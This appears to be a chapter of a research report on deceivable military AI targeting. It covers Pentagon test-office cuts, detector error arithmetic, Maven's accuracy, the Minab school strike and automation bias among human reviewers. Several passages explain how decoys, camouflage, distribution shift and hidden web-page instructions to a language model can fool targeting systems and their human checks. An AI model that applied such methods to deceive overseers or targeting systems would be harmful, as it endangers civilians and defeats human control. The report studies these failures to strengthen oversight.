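Testers were poorly equipped to apply these rules. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual, said in its annual report that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies (reported in Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). About six weeks later, Bastian told bidders in his slides that the Pentagon had no testing ground for AI red teams and no adequate tools for testing systems in realistic conditions.

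The test office then lost most of its staff. The armed services run the tests, while the office independently checks whether the tests are adequate and reports to Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office would also keep 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth said the office's work was redundant and not required by law, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

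GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the test office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise for it. A break in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Over the same period as the cuts, the number of programmes the test office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, GAO reports. Part of that fall is harmless, since some programmes had finished testing or no longer existed.

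Two of the losses are directly relevant to deceivable AI. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose acting head was a sponsor of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Staff also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare (which includes jamming), one of the methods SABER combines with attacks on AI. The cyber unit shrank less, from ten posts before the cuts to nine in January 2026.

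In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in a rapid procurement track called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use this track to avoid tests that the law requires.

Hegseth has defended the general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a useful drone are also in danger, so the trade can make sense for equipment whose faults show up quickly in use. It makes much less sense for a model that an enemy can fool, because the fault may not appear until the enemy exploits it. GAO reported a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. It reported no confirmed case, but that is weak evidence that there are none, because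 fewer people are looking.

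## How a misclassified target becomes a strike

A wrong label from a detector with an undiscovered fault does no harm until someone acts on it. How often staff see wrong labels depends as much on how rare real targets are as on how good the detector is. The arithmetic is similar to that of missile warning, except that an enemy can also change the numbers.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a drone surveys a district with 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are real targets. If its detector flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, it produces 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 31% of the alerts are right.

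The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that an alert is right = (targets / other vehicles) × (share of targets flagged / share of other vehicles flagged)

In this example, the odds that an alert is right are (50 / 9,950) × (0.90 / 0.01), or about 0.45, which means 45 right alerts for every 100 wrong ones. An alert raises the odds 90-fold from a starting point of 1 to 199. For nine in ten alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless vehicle in 2,000, instead of one in 100.

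Now the enemy hides half of the targets under nets and sets out 100 decoys, which the detector flags 90% of the time. The alerts consist of 22 or 23 real targets, 90 decoys and the same 100 harmless vehicles, so the share that are correct falls to about 11%. The detector hasn't changed, so a test on the old images would give the same results as before. The staff also have 212 alerts to check instead of 145, and if they have four hours, the time for each drops from about 100 seconds to 68.

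Checking helps more against accidental errors than against decoys. Say an analyst approves 95% of the real targets and rejects 90% of the harmless vehicles. Without the nets and decoys, the analyst approves 43 real targets and 10 harmless vehicles, so 81% of the approved targets are real. With them, if the decoys fool the analyst half the time, the analyst approves 21 real targets, 45 decoys and 10 harmless vehicles, so only 28% are real. The harmless vehicles are the most likely to have civilians in them.

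The same detector would do very well where nearly everything is a target. In a stretch of sea with 50 enemy ships and 10 others, it would flag 45 of the enemy ships and, nine times out of ten, none of the others. Manson has heard this argument for accepting weaker algorithms in a Pacific war than in a city (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). The argument holds only if civilian ships have had time to leave and the attacker knows where its own ships are.

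### What the later steps do with a wrong label

Suppose the detector labels a farmer's pickup "military vehicle" and an analyst confirms it. A tracker then carries the label from frame to frame. After an hour, the staff may feel surer that the pickup is military, although they have learned only where it went. If they share the detection with another unit and that unit repeats it in a report, they may also mistake the report for a second source.

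The label then distorts the check on civilian harm. Staff estimate how many civilians near the target a strike might hurt, but they count the people in the pickup as the enemy. A strike on a civilian pickup alone on an empty road can therefore appear to carry unusually little risk to civilians.

Even the last step, assessment, may not reveal the mistake. After the United States relaxed its targeting standards in Somalia, experts told The Intercept (2020) that the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. A military that does this will record a wrong strike as a success. If it then uses its strike records to judge or retrain the detector, the error will make the detector look better.

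### Who is harmed

| Error | What can follow | Who is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian taken for combatant | A strike on a car, a house or a person | The civilians there and anyone nearby |
| Friend taken for foe | An attack on the army's own troops or its allies | Friendly forces |
| Enemy taken for civilian | A real threat passes unchallenged | The troops or civilians it goes on to attack |
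| Decoy taken for a real target | A wasted weapon, and perhaps a launcher that gives away its position | The attacker, and anyone who lives near the decoy |
| The same error across a swarm | Many weapons make one mistake at once | Any of these groups, in larger numbers |

People made the first two errors long before they had automated detectors. In early 2017, an American aircraft struck a car in Mosul that the military believed was a car bomb. The journalist Azmat Khan found that the strike killed a couple and their two children, who were in the car fleeing the fighting, and three other civilians. In September 2016, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly fighters, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

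The third error makes the first more likely. A commander who has lost soldiers to a vehicle that the detector missed will want a lower threshold, and the detector will then flag more civilian cars.

Decoys mostly cost the attacker money. However, the defender chooses where they stand and therefore who lives next to them.

Drones that run the same model can all fail together, so a swarm can be more dangerous without making more errors on average. If each of 20 drones has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong target, the average is one mistake per attack, but over 20 attacks that may mean 19 with no mistakes and one in which every drone hits the wrong target. A few trials would probably show no problem. The drones would also strike at nearly the same time, so no one could learn from the first mistake before the others struck. Bateman and Manson describe a $100 million Pentagon prize for swarms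 that a soldier could direct by voice.

### How accurate the real systems are

Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, still cited these numbers in March 2026, but they are probably out of date. CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy figure.

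The formula also needs the number of harmless objects the models flagged, which the 60% figure doesn't include. Two reviews of Manson's book on Maven give figures that come closer to this. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the models' detections were wrong in Somalia, where they were first used. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, which would be 1,000 in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. On its busiest day, the American unit using Maven passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine, so picking out the real ones must have taken considerable work.

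The models' performance depended heavily on terrain. They succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, they made mistakes when there was snow or when Russian tanks had lost their turrets. Early on, the software even labelled some clouds as school buses. Retraining helps, but one algorithm might need 10,000 correctly labelled images.

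Deliberate concealment lowers detection rates further. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not a measurement, but he has no commercial reason to understate it.

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles was right about 25% of the time in a test, but its own estimate of its chance of being right was 90%. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then tested on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called the program "confidently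 wrong" and blamed the training data.

This is distribution shift, since the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles had all changed. (Simpson was talking about a test, although Livingstone describes the 25% as a result in "real conditions".) A planner who trusted the program's confidence and struck ten of its detections would expect one mistake but would make seven or eight.

### The van at Barisha

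A detection can lead to a mistaken strike even when the model's label is correct. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

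Shabibi believes this vehicle was a van in which two friends were driving Barakat Ahmad Barakat home. Barakat says all three had spent the day working at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right hand.

The Pentagon gave a different reason for the strike. According to its account, summarised in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), fighters had already shot at American troops, and the van drove past that spot towards more troops. An aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van and attacked it when it kept going. NPR (2023) reports that an official assessment in June 2020 concluded that the men were a threat because they hadn't heeded the warning, but NPR found that they had hardly any time to do so. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi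 Raid Were Combatants* (2020) notes that the military classified the dead men as combatants but found no weapons. After NPR's investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If these accounts are right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then inferred hostile intent from the van's route and its failure to stop. Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because without the detection the troops might have noticed the van later or not at all. Nobody outside the military can tell what they would have done then. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports.

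A more recent case is just as hard to interpret. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that machine learning had helped to identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian to die in strikes where a role for AI was acknowledged. The military later judged it "more likely than not" that the strikes had killed two civilians, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. His death does not show that a target was misclassified, because a strike on a correctly identified rocket launcher can also kill someone who lives nearby. The role of AI is now uncertain too, as Central Command has since said that it "did not know".

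### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's models arrived there in December 2017. The table shows its figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
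| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes that a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in four. The figures are therefore much better evidence that the United States struck more often than that its strikes became less accurate.

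Maven's developers wanted more strikes, since they built it to find more targets faster. But Donald Trump had reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a rule that commanders had to be nearly certain of hitting the target and of not harming civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could explain the increase in strikes.

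Maven's early history in Somalia makes the software an even less likely cause, at least at first. Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the first models judged each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off. They also flagged far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Kraus writes that the operators disconnected the software. The operators later resumed using it with help from a contractor, but the "after" column in the table includes a period when nobody was using it.

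The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports the group considers reasonably reliable, while the US military has confirmed five. The two periods in the new comparison already total 104 deaths, so the comparison probably includes some less reliable reports.

Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is easier to misread, because readers may assume that AI caused the rise in deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If it did, researchers could run a much better test by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

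### Can machine recognition protect civilians?

Supporters of military AI argue that more accurate targeting saves civilians, and they can point to mistakes people have made without it. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. Maven was not involved. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another, who had seen American troops attacked by their own side in 2011, told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human."

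The Pentagon's own figures contradict that last claim, because Maven identified 60% of objects and analysts identified 84%. The claim about Kabul is harder to judge. Correctly labelling the target as a car wouldn't have revealed who was in it, but a model that spotted children nearby might have stopped the strike.

US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the system detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. This is promising, but it is a single case, and a model that flags nearly everything would also have found the shepherd quickly. A fair test would also count Maven's false alarms on other videos.

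A detector that is worse than an analyst can still be useful if it catches objects the analyst misses. If the 84% and 60% are the shares of objects that the analyst and the detector find, and their misses are independent, both would miss only 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of objects. Independence is doubtful, since fog and darkness hinder people too. But in Somalia a model found a person hiding in bushes whom every analyst had missed.

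Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10% of them hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If better software halves that rate but lets the army strike 400 targets, it makes 20. CSIS credits the Maven Smart System with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States can strike in a day. If the United States used all of that capacity, the share of wrong strikes would have to fall by 90% to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. The total could still fall if faster strikes shortened the war or replaced less precise attacks. CSIS says that speed needn't reduce the quality of judgement, but it offers no data on civilian harm.

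That harm is getting harder to measure. In early 2026, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's team that assesses civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Livingstone cites.

Given these error rates, detectors would probably protect civilians best if armies used them to look for reasons not to strike. A model that searched the area for people just before a launch could use a very low detection threshold, because a false alarm would only cause a delay. But it couldn't detect people inside a building, so it would have done little to protect the children at the school in Minab if they were indoors when the missile arrived.

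## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. An American military database still listed the building as part of a naval base, years after it had become a school. The strike is relevant to deceivable AI, even though no enemy fooled a model, because a false label got through a targeting process in which people were supposed to check it. The Pentagon has investigated but hasn't published the results, so several steps in the account below rely on officials who spoke anonymously.

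### A base that became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings also appeared years before the strike. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. The school was easy to find, and Albergotti notes that Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings.

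At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a US official who gave a similar account and said that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

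The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the entry, reportedly using images that were seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence, so newer ones alone might not have helped. A reviewer also had to doubt the label, and would have had little reason to doubt it when looking at a walled building next to a naval base.

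The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at its civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped work on updating it. Either the school wasn't on the list or nobody compared the list with the targets.

### From the database to the order

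Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to people briefed on the preliminary findings (The New York Times, 2026). The software for developing targets had alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

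American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

Maven's role is the least certain part of the account. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that Maven ranked a target already in the database, proposed a weapon for it, or identified the building as a new target. One of the first two seems much more likely, since the building had been in the database for years. There is no public evidence that an image model labelled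 the school as military.

The language model inside Maven, Anthropic's Claude, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't establish that it suggested this one. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. His belief fits the Pentagon's description of how Maven works, but it isn't a finding of the inquiry.

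### The strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a normal school day in Iran. Staff at the school called parents and asked them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers said the first hit came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026).

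A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council also concluded that two munitions hit the school. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the first munition hit the lower floor. Children then moved upstairs, and the second hit them there. An Iranian education ministry spokesman said there were three hits, and the Associated Press could not verify the number. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is using in this war.

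Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck 12 structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound as well as the school. This pattern suggests that planners had treated the school as another building on the base.

### How many people died

The published death tolls differ by more than 20.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not specified |
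| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports them | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September | At least 156 | Most |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the figure of 175 comes from Iranian officials who spoke to *The New York Times*. The figure of 182 appears to rest on a misunderstanding. It counts 168 children and 14 adults, but the prosecutor had given 168 as the total for children and adults together. He lowered that total to 156 after a detailed investigation. The explosions left many bodies identifiable only by DNA tests, so early counts were bound to be unreliable.

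The prosecutor's list of 156 dead comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars checked the list against independent sources and initially matched 152 names. It has since identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In July it put the upper limit of the toll at 168. The evidence best supports a toll of just under 160, and outside groups can rarely name so many of the dead. Iran's use of the 168 figure in its propaganda is no reason to doubt the lower figures.

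### Four accounts of the cause

Four accounts have shaped the public debate. They answer somewhat different questions, and they had different evidence to work with.

| Account | Evidence | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semafor, March (Albergotti) | Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign | People failed to notice or record the school, and AI was not to blame |
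| CNN, July (Cohen) | Unnamed sources familiar with the matter | Commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials familiar with the unreleased inquiry | Old intelligence, a wrong classification, too little time and heavy reliance on AI |
| UN mission, September | Interviews, satellite images, videos and analysis of munitions | The missiles hit the building at which US forces had aimed them |

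Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report. They mostly described how such a target would normally reach the list and inferred from this what had probably happened at Minab. They also argued that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images or search the web. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. In any case, an analyst had already spotted the change, but it had not been entered in the database.

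Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on the role of AI because its sources knew the inquiry's findings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises that account as a chain of failures that included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Semafor's sources traced the false label to a database that people maintained, while Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people could have created the error and then trusted software that passed it on.

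A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the administration's staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts didn't cause the original error, which is much older. They may have removed people who would have found it, though according to Bryant the no-strike list was already out of date before the cuts.

The UN mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". This rules out a stray missile and accidental damage from a strike next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That wording is easy to misread, because the finding is about where the missile was aimed, not whether the officers knew that children were inside.

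The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces had committed the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said they had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). These findings are compatible with the strike having relied on an outdated record. The mission could not see what American officers saw on their screens, and Washington did not answer its three letters (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Its findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department have rejected them (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

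Physical evidence shows that the building had long been separate from the base and that an American missile hit it. The names of the dead are also well documented. The accounts of the analyst's note, the bypassed alerts and Maven's recommendation all come from unnamed officials. The note is the best supported of the three because several news organisations have reported it independently. How long the reviewers looked at this target is unknown. US forces struck at least one target every 86 seconds on average on the first day, but staff had had years to check the list that included the Minab compound.

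### An inquiry nobody outside has read

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

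A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a version of the report in April. Central Command kept it, and the official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Donald Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and Hegseth promised to release the findings when the time was right. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, whereas the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

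According to Cohen's sources, even within the military, Central Command let only a handful of officers see material from the investigators' interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes on Iran continued.

### What a case without deception can show

There is no public evidence that Iran disguised the school, planted false data or interfered with American software. The closest technical parallel is distribution shift, because the label "IRGC facility" was correct when someone entered it and the site later changed. But a database entry isn't the output of a learned model, so the strike provides no evidence about how often detectors fail or how easily an enemy can fool them.

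The strike does provide evidence about what happens once a false label is in the system. After the building was listed in the database as a military site, the later steps dealt with how to hit it. A false label from a deceived detector would reach many of the same people, and in one respect it would be harder to catch. The Minab entry was old, and the software warned about its age. A new detection would carry a current date, so it would not trigger that warning, and it might also have a high confidence score.

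One disaster can't show how often human review fails, and there is no public count of the wrong targets reviewers removed before the strikes on Iran or of the other wrong targets they missed. People outside the inquiry also can't tell whether the school would have survived without Maven, because the false record existed independently of the software and a slower campaign might have struck the compound too.

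AI may have contributed most through speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials told *Newsweek* the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The interviews with reviewers at Central Command might show whether they also trusted Maven's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

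### More AI to check the intelligence

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

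A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 civilian sites with outdated entries. A model that flags 80% of those sites and 5% of the other targets would produce about 58 flags, 8 of them correct. Analysts spending half an hour on each flag could check them all in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But two civilian sites would remain among the 942 unflagged targets, which staff might check less carefully.

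The changes leave two of the reported causes in place. Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official database, so other users may keep using it. If CNN's sources are right, Central Command already had warnings and its commanders bypassed them. Another warning helps only if someone has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead. A rule that blocked any target whose intelligence was too old would have stopped this strike without any machine learning, provided that commanders couldn't override it for convenience.

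Checking targets against public information also gives an opponent a new way to deceive the system. Anyone can add a fake school to an online map or paint a football pitch beside a barracks, and a web page can contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads it. The risk is smallest if the check can delay a strike but never count as approval for one. An enemy could then use false information to protect a real base, and the attacker would lose a target, but a page saying that a school had closed would not be enough to get the building bombed.

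## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

Human approval did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Requiring approval prevents a wrong strike only if the approver has evidence that the target is wrong and enough time to consider it.

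### Three forms of oversight

Armies can supervise a weapon or a targeting system in three main ways. They differ most in what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval ("human in the loop") | Authorises each attack | No attack takes place |
| Veto ("human on the loop") | Watches and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead |
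| Limits set beforehand ("human out of the loop") | Chooses the area, the time and the type of target | The weapon attacks whatever fits the limits |

A distracted supervisor causes a missed target if the weapon needs approval to fire, and possibly a wrong strike if it fires unless vetoed. In practice the difference can shrink, because approval also becomes the default when an officer has clicked "approve" 200 times in a shift and has to write an explanation only for a refusal.

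All three forms of human oversight are better at catching false targets than missed ones. If a painted pattern hides a truck from the detector, no box appears around the truck, so the supervisor has nothing to approve or veto.

### When a check removes errors

Suppose a detector produces 100 false alerts and human reviewers reject 90 of them, leaving 10. If the reviewers instead see only the machine's evidence (a box, a label and a confidence score) and therefore accept 70, the army can still truthfully say that a human approved every target.

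In the earlier example of a drone over a district with 10,000 vehicles, a careful check raised the share of right targets from 31% to 81%. Reviewers who approve 95% of the real targets but also 70% of the false ones raise it only to 38%, which is hardly worth their time. What counts is the ratio

share of real targets approved / share of false targets approved

which is 9.5 for the careful check (95% / 10%) and about 1.4 for the careless one. Suspicion alone doesn't help. A reviewer who rejects nine alerts in ten regardless of what they show has a ratio of 1, and the mix of right and wrong targets stays as it was.

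Adding reviewers removes careless mistakes, but not errors that come from the evidence itself. Suppose a system raises 100 false alerts and the first reviewer rejects 90 of them. If a second reviewer also rejects 90% of false alerts, and the two make unrelated mistakes, only one of the 100 gets past both. But if 8 of the 10 that got past the first reviewer are good dummies, which look real in every available image, the second reviewer will accept those too, and about 8 will remain.

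### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

Rather inconveniently, good machines make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. To see why this matters, suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and its wary reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 in 100 get through. A better model is wrong 2% of the time, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20%, so 1.6 in 100 get through. Most of the improvement has disappeared.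 Now an enemy finds a pattern that makes the better model wrong 30% of the time. Until the reviewers notice, 24 in 100 errors get through, compared with 6 if they had stayed wary. (The percentages are invented, but they show how an opponent can profit from a model's good record.)

Under time pressure, supervisors have little to go on except the machine's answer. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, also names stress and organisational pressure, which make a short deadline harder to resist. An analyst who thinks a target looks odd has to delay other people to say so.

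Supervisors can also lose the skill to catch errors. Analysts who once searched whole videos but now only check the boxes that software draws get little practice at finding a vehicle the software missed. This loss is too slow for short experiments to measure. The cyber agencies warn plant operators about the same problem.

Supervisors can miss a machine's errors because they rely on the same data, a problem that better supervisors can't fix. If a model misjudges 10% of targets and a supervisor with separate evidence independently misjudges 10%, both will misjudge the same target in 1% of cases. If the supervisor relies on the same database entry or foggy picture as the model, that figure can be close to 10%.

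In a 2026 near miss, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The report included output from an analyst's AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN (summarised in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Military planes were already in the air when officials discovered the error (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026).

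Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. People also caught the error, though very late. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

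### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot didn't use learned models, so the accidents aren't evidence of how such models fail, but official inquiries examined why trained crews accepted the system's labels.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew's system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Nothing came back, and the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong:

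- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
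- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

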